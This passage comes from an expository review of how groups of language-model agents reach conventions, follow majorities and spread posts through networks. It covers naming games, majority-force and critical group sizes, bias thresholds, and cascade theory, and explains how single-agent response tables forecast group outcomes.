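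The rate equation leaves out chance, which decides much of what happens in a small group. After two agents match, both almost always repeat the word, so a group of three or four can settle on one word within a few rounds. Flint and colleagues conclude that the result in small groups mostly reflects the agents' initial preference. For example, if two agents each say "straight" first with probability 0.6, and their first words match, that word is "straight" 69 per cent of the time.

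In a large group, most agents meet partners with different histories before the group agrees on a word. They spend longer with mixed memories, which may lead the model to favour the other word. A trial with five Llama agents barely tests how the model answers with mixed memories, and asking one agent one question doesn't test this at all.

Often the only problem with a small trial is that its outcome is too uncertain. In a group of N agents, chance shifts the shares by an amount of order 1/√N, so the gap between the group's expected path and the edge of the basin, measured in standard deviations, should grow roughly like √N. Ten GPT agents settle on "African" 72 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.58 standard deviations. For 100 agents, the predicted gap is 0.58 × √10 = 1.84, or 97 per cent, close to the measured 98.1 per cent.

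The same rule fails badly for Llama. Groups of five favour "straight", as single agents do, so scaling up from them would predict near-certain agreement on "straight", but large groups agree on "gay". On {old, young}, a small trial would predict agreement, but large groups reach none. The rate equation gives the right answer in both cases. However, for three GPT agents it would predict "African" every time, when the real figure is 60 per cent, and it doesn't give the group size above which its forecast holds. To find that size, a forecaster has to simulate groups of many sizes, which takes little compute with the table.

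The six-state game of Yardim and colleagues started exactly on a tipping point, so adding agents only delayed the moment when random variation pushed it to one side. The group of language models usually starts some distance inside one basin, and the group size at which the result becomes certain depends on that distance.

### How many runs an outcome probability needs

A run of the naming game produces one word, however many agents take part. Estimating the probability that a group settles on "African" is therefore a polling problem in which each run is one respondent. If both words are equally likely, which is the worst case, the pollsters' formula gives these margins at 95 per cent confidence:

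| Runs (R) | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 |
| 40 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 9,604 | 1 |

Ashery and colleagues had 40 runs or fewer per condition, enough to show that some letters win far more often than others but not to measure how much more often. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of the naming game with 16 agents, allows a standard error of up to about 0.12 in each condition, which corresponds to about 17 runs and a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The 1,000 runs by Flint and colleagues give much more precise estimates, although about two in 44 estimates can be expected to miss by more than their margin of error.

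Just identifying the favourite word takes fewer runs. If a group settles on a word 72 per cent of the time, that word has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after about a dozen runs. At 60 per cent, reaching the same probability takes about 70 runs.

A claim that one word is certain to win needs many runs to support it. If all R runs end on the same word, the other word could still have a probability of up to about 3/R, which is 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs and about 7 per cent after 40.

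More runs do not correct for the wrong group size. A thousand runs with five Llama agents would measure precisely how often five agents agree on "straight", but the result would mislead anyone planning to use fifty.

### Changing the prompt or the model

The forecasts are only as accurate as the table, which applies to one model and one prompt. Flint and colleagues found the same kinds of size effect with other temperatures, memory lengths and payoffs. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups were also more one-sided than smaller ones. All the groups consisted of copies of a single model.

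Other changes have larger effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve models with downloadable weights. At the standard settings, ten models usually formed a convention. Phi-3 did so in 90 per cent of runs, but in none when the prompt gave each agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B formed a convention only when its agents received a self-interested character, and then it always did. Bin Tareaf also tried to overturn the conventions of nine models with a committed minority of agents. The share needed ranged from 20 per cent to more than the 40 per cent maximum tested.

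The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in the first study could be reproducing memorised experiments. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that this can spoil some experiments, but maintain that it doesn't rule out studying dynamics that emerge in the group. Their original study had also found biased agreement with reworded prompts and with random strings of characters in place of letters. The objection matters a great deal when the agents are used as stand-ins for people, but less when predicting the agents themselves, since the table records what the model does whatever the reason.

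A table can also be too coarse. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied the older version of the game, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and a language model answers yes or no for the listener. After a yes, both agents drop every other word, and after a no, the listener adds the word to its list. De Nobili and colleagues summarise the model with two numbers: π, the probability of a yes when the word is already on the list, and φ, the probability of a yes when it isn't. Their mean-field calculation for two competing words predicts agreement if

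3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

For Phi-3 at the highest temperature, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04. These values make the left side −0.18, so the formula predicts no agreement, but a population of 150 agreed within about 10,000 encounters. At the lowest temperature, π was about 0.75 and φ was near zero, so the formula predicts agreement, but about seven words were still in use after 90,000 encounters. By then the agents' lists had grown to around thirty words, and the formula covers only two.

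## Groups of language models that follow the majority

In the naming game, each agent meets one partner at a time, but agents in a market can often see what all the others are doing, for example through a running count of who has sold. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied a simple version of this in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. N copies of one language model each hold one of two opinions with meaningless names, "k" and "z". At each step, the experimenters pick an agent at random, show it a list of all the other agents' opinions and ask which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and gain nothing by agreeing.

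### How strongly an agent follows the majority

Let m be the average opinion, counting k as +1 and z as −1. An even split gives m = 0, a split of 75 to 25 per cent gives m = 0.5, and full agreement on k gives m = 1. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks k at each value of m. For nine of their ten models, the response function was close to

P(m) = (tanh(bm) + 1) / 2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number b, which they call the majority force, is the strength of majority-following. If b is 0, the agent tosses a coin. Faced with a 75 to 25 majority, an agent joins it with probability 73 per cent if b is 1 and 88 per cent if b is 2. (The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.)

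The same formula describes a standard model of magnets, the Curie–Weiss model, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others. In a very large group the average opinion stops changing when

m = tanh(bm)

If all the agents updated at once, with b = 2 and a slight majority for k (m = 0.1), m would rise to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settle at 0.957, with about 98 per cent of the agents on one side. With b = 0.5 and a clear majority (m = 0.6), m would fall to 0.29, 0.14 and 0.07, and the majority would vanish. Updating one agent at a time leads to the same final values of m.

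As with Granovetter's threshold curve, the outcome depends on the slope. Near an even split, tanh(bm) is about b × m, so a small majority grows if b is above 1 and shrinks if b is below 1. When b is close to 1, a small error in b can greatly change the predicted split. If b is 1.05, the group settles at about 68 to 32, and if b is 0.95, it stays evenly split.

If b is close to 1 and the formula holds, about 1,000 answers from one agent to lists with a 95 to 5 majority are enough to estimate b with a standard error of 0.05. But the lists have to be as long as those in the real group, because b can depend on N.

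### The group size at which full agreement stops

Even with b = 2, about 2 per cent of a very large group dissents at any moment. In a group of 50, that is one agent on average, and chance soon brings the number to zero. In a group of 1,000, it is about 21 agents, and the probability that no agent dissents at a given moment is less than one in a hundred million.

When b is large, the share of dissenters is about e^(−2b). The expected number is therefore one when N = e^(2b), or equivalently when

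b = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold from the size of the random variations around the resting point. When b is above the threshold, the time to reach full agreement grows only logarithmically with N, but when b is below it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never agrees completely.

For most of the models, b fell and the threshold rose as the group grew. The critical population size is the N at which the two meet. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All of these models are from 2024. The critical population size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

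In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents had time for about ten updates each. If they had not all agreed by then, the group split in two by opinion and each part started again. The original group and several of the smaller groups split, but a group of 25 agreed quickly and stayed together.

A forecaster who measured b in a small group and applied it to a large one would therefore predict the wrong outcome. At 30 agents, Llama 3 70B has a b of about 1.7. If b kept that value in a very large group, 96 per cent of the agents would end up on one side. If it drops below 1 as the group grows, the agents will instead stay close to an even split.

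### Disagreement over why b falls

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that models follow the majority less reliably in larger groups because of the social wording of the question, not because they lose count in long lists. When asked to name the most frequent letter in a list of 501 with nearly equal counts, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. Yet as an agent choosing an opinion, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority even in a group of 20.

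Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, put the same question to six models and reached a different conclusion. The models always followed a 75 to 25 majority, whatever the group size, but followed weak majorities less as the list got longer. When he added the number of agents on each side to GPT-4o's prompt, its b stopped falling. He therefore attributes the critical population size to the difficulty of reading a long list.

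He also reports that GPT-4o's b stays constant when the question is only which opinion is more common. He takes this as support, but the result seems to fit the counting tests of De Marzo and colleagues at least as well. GPT-4o may be able to judge a long list when asked, but not do so reliably when choosing an opinion. In either case, a group that sees a counter can behave differently from a group that sees a list, even if all the agents run the same model.

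The two papers also define the critical population size differently. Itkin uses the size at which b falls to 1, where a lasting majority disappears. He attributes this definition to De Marzo and colleagues, but their revised paper uses the size at which b falls to ½ ln N. That threshold is already above 1 in groups of eight, so it gives a smaller critical size if b falls steadily as the population grows.

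| Model | De Marzo and colleagues: full agreement stops | Itkin: lasting majority stops |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek | – | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | – | none |

Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Itkin estimates b at around 7 for GPT-4o, far above the 2.2 that De Marzo and colleagues' threshold implies at 80 agents. He notes that his method overestimates b in small groups.

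Whether DeepSeek has a critical population size depends on the definition. Its b stays at about 1.9 whatever the group size, so it has none by Itkin's definition. By the other definition, its critical size is e^3.8, or about 45 agents. A thousand DeepSeek agents should settle with about 97 per cent on one side and never agree completely. That much agreement may be enough for forecasting a market crash, but not for a system that requires unanimity.

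In newer models, b declines less with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured the response functions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In all three, b stayed about the same or rose slightly as the group grew.

### When the agents prefer one side

Real questions rarely have two equally attractive answers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and tested nine models. The response function needed one more number, the bias h:

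P(m) = (tanh(b(m + h)) + 1) / 2

A positive h favours the first opinion. For example, if b = 2 and h = 0.1, a very large group that starts evenly split ends with nearly 99 per cent holding the first opinion. But if the share starting with the second opinion is above a tipping point of about 60 per cent, the group ends with about 97 per cent holding the second opinion.

If the bias is strong enough, the second outcome disappears. It exists only when b is above 1 and the size of h is below

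√(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) × artanh(√(1 − 1/b))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For b = 2 the limit is 0.27. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. They then started groups of each model with 95 per cent of the agents on the opinion the model disfavours, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The formula separated the pairs where groups stayed there from the pairs where they returned.

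They also added stubborn agents, which correspond to the committed minority in the naming game. With b = 2 and h = 0.1, their theory implies that 14 or 15 stubborn agents can overturn 50 ordinary agents who agree on the preferred opinion, while six can overturn agreement on the other opinion. The ordinary agents do not return to their original opinion when the stubborn ones leave. In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the majority among 50 ordinary ones on one question about gender. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because Gemma's bias was too strong.

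The bias h tended to shrink as groups grew. A forecaster who measured it with 20 agents could conclude that a group would always return to its preferred opinion, even though a group of 500 might not. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved some pairs across the boundary.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applied the same kind of model to debates, which typically involve three to ten agents. In groups this small, chance can produce agreement where the theory for large groups rules it out, and the sudden change predicted at a critical strength becomes gradual. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios and discussed them. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares spread through the group within a round or two, and the portfolios did worse. Making choices more random or mixing different kinds of agents made the groups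 less prone to this.

### Networks of friends and opponents

In the studies described so far, each agent saw the opinions of the whole group and nothing else. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that exchange written arguments over a network, using simulations of about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. Each agent had a persona. For political statements this was a short profile of a person, and for mathematics problems with two possible answers it was the worked solution to a different problem. The network made some pairs of agents friendly and others unfriendly.

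In each of eight rounds, every agent read its latest messages, sorted into a friendly and an unfriendly inbox. It then answered the question five times, which gave an average opinion, and sent its contacts its current position with one reason. El and colleagues predict an agent's next opinion from

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = F × (sum of friends' opinions) + U × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions) + g

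Each opinion counts as +1 or −1, and F and U are the weights of friendly and unfriendly contacts. The number g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its persona and the question. This is a version of the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom responds only to its neighbours. If all the agents are friends with one another and g is zero, the model gives the same S-shaped curve as P(m).

F was clearly positive for all four models and both kinds of question, ranging from 0.99 to 3.03. U was never above 0.73 and was clearly negative only for GPT-4o mini on political statements, at −0.47. The agents therefore copied their friends but barely opposed their opponents, which helps explain why most communities moved towards consensus instead of splitting into two lasting camps.

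Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts "no change" would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately in four cases (the agent switches or stays, and ends at +1 or −1) and average the results. "No change" then scores exactly 50 per cent for the next round. On unseen questions, their rule scored 75 to 86 per cent for the next round. It scored 61 to 77 per cent when it predicted all eight rounds from only the initial opinions.

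They fitted the rule on random networks and tested it on other kinds with GPT-4o mini. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Network | Political, next round | Political, all rounds | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random networks | 86.3 | 77.2 | 85.0 | 65.9 |
| Low-rank (a few factors determine the ties) | 95.1 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 80.7 |
| Square grid | 92.6 | 83.5 | 94.7 | 70.9 |
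| Triangular grid | 85.3 | 73.2 | 88.1 | 59.7 |

Knowing the network helped prediction more in some cases than in others. El and colleagues compared their rule with a mean-field rule that pulls every agent towards the community's average. Over all eight rounds on new random networks, their rule scored 20 points higher for GPT-4o mini on political statements. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics, the gap was less than half a point.

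It is harder to predict how a single community will end up than to predict what share of communities will end up each way. El and colleagues ran each combination of personas, question and network four times, and runs of the same combination often ended differently, for example with a lasting majority in one and a split in another. The fitted rule reproduced the share of communities that ended each way to within about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. But it predicted that individual agents would change their minds more often than they did.

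In another test, 32 agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule scored about as well as in the smaller communities, at 80 to 82 per cent for the next round and 67 to 70 per cent for all rounds. El and colleagues do not report using a rule fitted in a small community to predict a larger one, so the study does not show whether F and U change with group size as b did for the 2024 models.

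### When each agent holds different evidence

A larger group may also know more. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a group of agents tries to identify a hidden flag from 28 possibilities. Each agent sees a fragment, a sixteenth of the flag. Agents then pair up at random, and one tells the other which country it suspects and why.

With GPT-4o agents, the average share naming the right country was highest in groups of 16, among sizes from 4 to 128. The kind of failure also changed. In the table, agreement means that nearly everyone names the same country, and a split means that at least two countries keep substantial support. The ranges show how the results change as Pavlova and Tanaka vary the cut-offs for "nearly everyone" and "substantial":

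| Agents (N) | Agreement on the right country | Agreement on a wrong country | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

With about 40 runs per size, the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the shift from wrong agreement to splits is too large to be due to chance. A trial with four agents would therefore point to the wrong kind of failure for a group of 128.

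Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern with a model of two countries, the true one and a similar-looking rival. Some fragments point clearly to the truth, some clearly to the rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear fragments never change their answers, and the others copy what they hear. In one setting of the model, 29 per cent of fragments favour the truth and 16 per cent the rival. A group of four then has a 25 per cent chance of containing no agent with clear evidence for the truth. With 16 agents that chance falls to 0.4 per cent, but the chance that at least one agent has clear evidence for the rival rises from 50 to 94 per cent. A group that contains clear evidence for both countries stays divided.

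If no agent has clear evidence, the outcome depends on chance and on any slight preference the copiers have for one answer. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had already studied groups that reach agreement by copying one another's arbitrary choices. If agents accept one answer about 10 per cent more readily than the other and the group starts evenly divided, Pavlova and Tanaka's formula gives that answer a 62 per cent chance of winning with 10 agents and a 99 per cent chance with 100.

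The model doesn't fully explain the peak. If copiers have no preference between the countries, the expected share naming the right one never falls as the group grows. Pavlova and Tanaka get a peak by giving copiers a preference for the truth and using the mix of evidence measured in each run. That peak comes at 32 agents instead of 16.

They also gave one eighth of the agents a fragment that reliably identifies the flag. After ten rounds, accuracy had risen by about 40 percentage points in groups of 8 but by only 17 in groups of 128. A small trial can therefore overstate an intervention's effect on a larger group, even when the intervention reaches the same share of agents in both.

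## Posts spreading through networks of language-model agents

De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the opinions of the whole group. On a social network, agents see only what the accounts they follow have done, and one agent may follow two accounts while another follows a hundred. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that a forecaster can still predict the whole network from the behaviour of one agent if the forecaster has tested that agent with every number of followed accounts that occurs in the network.

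### A thousand agents and four posts

An agent's degree, d, is the number of accounts it follows. Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network, each with N = 1,000 agents. Two are Erdős–Rényi networks, which link agents at random, with average degrees of 2 and 5. The third is a Barabási–Albert network, which is built by adding agents one at a time and linking each to three existing agents, with a higher chance of choosing those that already have many links. Its average degree is about 6, but most agents have a degree between 3 and 5, and a few hubs have degrees of up to 155.

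Every agent runs Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The prompt describes the agent as a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement. It gives the text of a post, how many accounts the agent follows, and how many of those support the post, then asks whether the agent would reshare it, yes or no. The four posts say that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

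A cascade runs as follows:

1. A randomly chosen share of the agents, the starting share, shares the post.
2. In each round, every agent that has not shared decides whether to do so if its number of sharing contacts has just gone up.
3. Agents that decline get another chance when more of their contacts share. Agents that share never take it back.
4. The cascade ends when a round brings no new sharers.

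Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 starting shares for almost every combination of post and network. They define the tipping share as the starting share at which a cascade reaches half of the agents. The tipping share ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the Barabási–Albert networks, depending on the post.

### Asking one agent two hundred times

The response function here is f(m, d). It gives the chance that an agent with d contacts, m of whom have shared the post, says yes when asked once. To measure it, Baumann and Starnini sent the same prompt 200 times for each post and each pair of m and d, and counted the yes answers. If the model refused to take a position five times in a row, they tossed a coin for it. (That seems generous to a post that the model doesn't want to touch, since an agent that refuses to answer would presumably not share.)

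Each point is a poll with 200 answers, so its standard error is at most √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is therefore at most about 7 points, the same as for the regulator who examines 200 trading programs.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depends on both the number and the fraction of its contacts that have shared it, whereas threshold models usually assume that only one of these matters. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shares it with probability 0.01 at most. If it sees 20 of 100 share it, the same fraction, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once 28 to 34 per cent of them (about six or seven accounts) have done so. With 152 contacts, the threshold falls to 8 to 12 per cent but rises to 12 to 18 accounts.

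The four posts differ most when an agent has few contacts. The table gives the measured response to a single sharer and the tipping shares that follow from the full response function:

| Post | f(1, 2) | f(1, 3) | Tipping share, random network, 2 contacts on average | Tipping share, random network, 5 contacts on average | Tipping share, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
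| Stop migration | 0.04 | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For people, the evidence on how degree affects spreading is mixed. Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016), in *Local cascades induced global contagion*, followed Skype users as they began paying for credit. The fraction of a user's contacts who had paid before the user did had the same distribution whether the user had few contacts or many. On Twitter, Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, found that highly connected users were less likely to pass on any particular tweet, because they divided their attention among more tweets. The Mistral agents don't divide their attention this way, because each prompt contains only one post.

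### From one agent's answers to a whole cascade

A forecaster who has f(m, d) can simulate cascades with little compute by replacing every call to the model with a random draw. The forecaster can also calculate the average result without simulation, using a mean-field theory of cascades on networks that Gleeson and Cahalane published in 2007.

**Count the repeated chances.** An agent with three sharing contacts has usually had three chances to share. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

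F(m, d) = 1 − (1 − f(1, d)) × (1 − f(2, d)) × … × (1 − f(m, d))

For example, if the probability of sharing is 0.2 with one sharing contact and 0.5 with two, then F(2, d) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is equivalent to giving each agent a hidden threshold, drawn once at random, as in Granovetter's model but with thresholds that depend on degree. F never falls as m rises, although the measured f sometimes does for agents with many contacts.

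Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared the post. The more links an agent has, the more likely a randomly chosen link is to lead to it. If p(d) is the share of agents with degree d, a link leads to such an agent with probability w(d) = d × p(d) / (average degree).

**Average over its other contacts.** The agent at the end of the link has d − 1 other contacts, each of whom has shared with probability q. Let B(m; n, q) be the binomial probability that exactly m out of n have shared, and ρ the starting share. Then

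q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ w(d) × B(m; d − 1, q) × F(m, d), summed over d and m

To find the first solution, we start from q = 0, calculate the right-hand side, substitute the result for q, and repeat until q stops changing. As with Granovetter's threshold curve, the cascade stops at the first point where the curve meets the diagonal.

**Calculate the final share.** A randomly chosen agent has d contacts who could have influenced it, so

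final share = ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ p(d) × B(m; d, q) × F(m, d)

Suppose every agent has exactly three contacts, 5 per cent share at the start, and f is 0.2 for one sharing contact, 0.5 for two and 1 for three. Then q settles at 0.083, and the post reaches about 10 per cent of the agents. If f for one sharing contact is 0.82 instead of 0.2, q settles at 0.89 and the post reaches 97 per cent.

We leave out the link by which we reached the agent because a contact who shared only after seeing the agent share can't have caused the agent to share. A simpler mean-field theory omits this correction and treats an agent's state as independent of its neighbours' states. Porter and Gleeson (2014), in *Dynamical Systems on Networks*, tested this theory on networks where every agent has four contacts and joins when two of them have joined. The theory predicted that the behaviour would spread to everyone, but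 in simulations it reached only a very small fraction of agents.

Whether a small start can spread depends on how many further sharers each new sharer brings in by being somebody's only sharing contact:

Σ w(d) × (d − 1) × F(1, d), summed over d

The sociologist Duncan Watts showed in 2002 that a tiny start can grow into a large cascade when each sharer prompts, on average, more than one other agent to share. On the sparsest network, this average is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other three. At 0.79, each initial sharer leads to almost five sharers in total, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.79) = 4.8). As the post spreads, agents with two sharing contacts add enough further sharing to produce a large cascade. A starting share of 1.6 per cent then reaches about 73 per cent of the agents. This is nearly all the agents it could reach, since about a fifth of the agents on such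 a sparse network have no connection to the main part.

Forecasts from f(m, d), including those of the tipping shares, closely matched the full simulations on all three kinds of network. The simulated agents have no memory and see only the post, m and d, so a table of their answers to every such prompt describes them completely. The match therefore mainly confirms that the cascade theory works on these networks. This makes it odd that the police post, and to a lesser extent the post on limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than forecast.

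Near the tipping share, the forecast is also only an average, because individual runs there either spread widely or die out.

### Giving every agent the same response

Measuring f(m, d) up to 155 contacts takes about two million queries per post. Running a cascade directly on the network with hubs takes at most about 6,000, so the same number of queries could run more than 300 cascades. The obvious way to use fewer queries is to ignore the degree.

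Baumann and Starnini tried five ways of doing this. Three average the measured curves over degrees, as functions of the fraction of contacts who have shared. The other two take the curve for the largest degree, 155, and give it to everybody, which imitates a measurement in one large group. The errors below are the gaps between the final share each method predicts and the one that follows from the full table, averaged over starting shares from 0.5 to 30 per cent and over all twelve combinations of post and network:

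| Response given to every agent | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average over degrees, each degree counting once | 14 |
| Average weighted by how many agents have each degree | 9 |
| Average weighted by how often a link leads to each degree | 8 |
| Response at 155 contacts, read by fraction | 34 |
| Response at 155 contacts, read by number | 45 |

The first average does badly on the network with hubs because it counts a degree that one agent has as heavily as a degree that hundreds have. Degrees of 10 and above belong to 11 per cent of the agents but make up 94 per cent of the average. Well-connected agents share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so using this average makes every agent behave almost like a hub. The predicted starting share needed to set off a global cascade is therefore 1 per cent or less, while the real tipping shares are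 between 4 and 13 per cent.

That average is easy to beat, and a forecaster who tested randomly chosen agents would get a result closer to the second average. The weighted averages are better overall, but both are off by at least about 3 points in all twelve cases.

The response measured at 155 contacts gives poor predictions for agents with few contacts. If it is applied by the fraction of contacts who have shared, an agent with three contacts shares as soon as one of them does, because a third of a hub's contacts is enough to make the hub share. If it is applied by the number who have shared, agents with few contacts wait for more sharers than they have contacts, and the post hardly spreads. De Marzo and colleagues applied their measurements only to groups where everybody sees everybody, so their forecasts don't have this problem, but a forecaster can't apply the same measurements to a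 social network.

### Why the network alone doesn't reveal the error

If the error depended only on the network, a forecaster could measure an average response and correct the result. Baumann and Starnini worked out what the error does depend on. Let F be the true response, with repeated chances counted, and F̄ the one that follows from the average. As long as the two are close, the error in the final share is approximately

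Σ W(m, d) × (F(m, d) − F̄(m, d)), summed over m and d

with the weights

W(m, d) = (1 − ρ) × [ p(d) × B(m; d, q) + R/(1 − s) × w(d) × B(m; d − 1, q) ]

Here R is how fast the final share rises with q, and s is the slope of the equation for q at its solution. Both come from the averaged response.

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect on agents who answer differently from the average. The second is the effect on everyone those agents then influence. The factor 1/(1 − s) also multiplied sampling errors in Granovetter's crowd, and it grows without limit near the tipping share. The second term also gives extra weight to hubs, because links lead to them more often.

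The weights are never negative, so the direction of the forecast's error depends on whether the average is too high or too low at the combinations of m and d that the cascade reaches. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average gives an agent with one sharer among three contacts a probability of 0.45, but the measured value is 0.82, and the forecast is too low by up to 50 points. The forecasts for the other three posts on the same network are too high, so no single correction can be right for all four posts.

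The size of the error also differs between posts. On the random network with an average of 5 contacts per agent, three posts depended on degree almost equally strongly, by a summary measure of the gap between F and F̄, but their average errors were 4, 7 and 11 points. Baumann and Starnini also started from networks where every agent had seven contacts and moved links towards the better-connected agents. The error was zero at first, because all agents had the same degree, and rose to between 17 and 30 points, depending on the post.

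The formula gave the shift in the tipping share to within 10 per cent on the random network with 5 contacts on average, but overstated the largest error on the sparsest network by about a third. On the network with hubs, the two cascades are too far apart for the formula to apply, so the forecaster has to solve the full equations twice.

The weights suggest which degrees to measure. On the network with hubs, 71 per cent of agents have 3, 4 or 5 contacts, and measuring all the points for those degrees takes only 2,400 queries per post. Hubs require many more queries because an agent with d contacts needs d separate points. Measuring every degree up to 1,000 would take about 100 million queries. Interpolating between measured degrees would take far fewer, but whether the responses are regular enough for interpolation is an open question.

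### Networks where friends know each other

The cascade theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely contacts of one another. That is nearly true of the networks Baumann and Starnini built, but in real social networks friends of friends are often friends. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared theory of this kind with simulations on real networks. The theory accurately predicted where cascade size changes suddenly on a Facebook network and a map of the internet, but not on the other networks tested. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, extended the theory to one family of networks with many triangles of mutual contacts.

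Triangles in the network also seem to matter when the agents are language models. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, placed 30 agents on networks with the same average degree and gave them a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The claim reached 67 per cent of the agents on average when an agent's neighbours were often linked to each other, compared with 43 per cent when the links were close to random. Claims that need several supporters spread better in networks with many triangles, because a few early believers share the same contacts.

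However, the prompt always described the agent as having ten peers, so the experimenters converted the fraction of its real contacts who believed the claim into a number out of ten. The results hold for agents who receive that prompt. Agents told their true numbers could behave quite differently, since responses to 2 of 10 and 20 of 100 were far apart.

Ignoring degree is safer in the naming game, because an agent sees only its last five encounters and its prompt never includes the number of its contacts. Passaro and colleagues applied the tables of answers from that game to networks, assuming that an agent's position didn't affect its response. The network still had a large effect on the outcome. With the most unequal spread of contacts, overturning a convention took a median of 3 per cent of agents if they were hubs, 16 per cent if they were randomly placed, and 35 per cent if they were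 the agents with the fewest contacts.

### Other models, and agents that see more than a count

Baumann and Starnini tested one model with one prompt, and other models respond very differently to their peers. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini could change its opinion when only a minority did. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from the choices they made alone. A response measured on a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be a poor guide to how more capable agents respond.

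Predicting a network of mixed models requires at least one response function per model, and perhaps more. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models reconsider a decision after reading a dissenting peer's answer and explanation. The result depended more on which model was reading than on which had written the answer, but the pairing also mattered. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was influenced less by other models than by copies of itself, while Llama 3.3 70B was influenced more. Testing a model only among its own copies can therefore misestimate how much other models will influence it.

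Who shares a post can matter as much as how many do. In one test by Banerjee and Moghaddas, it took three expert peers to make a plausible claim convincing, or more than nine unreliable ones. They also let agents drop a belief, which agents who reshare posts can't do. Once everyone believed the claim, the group kept believing it even after the experimenters removed all the agents whose belief was fixed, so the outcome depended on the group's history as well as its present state.

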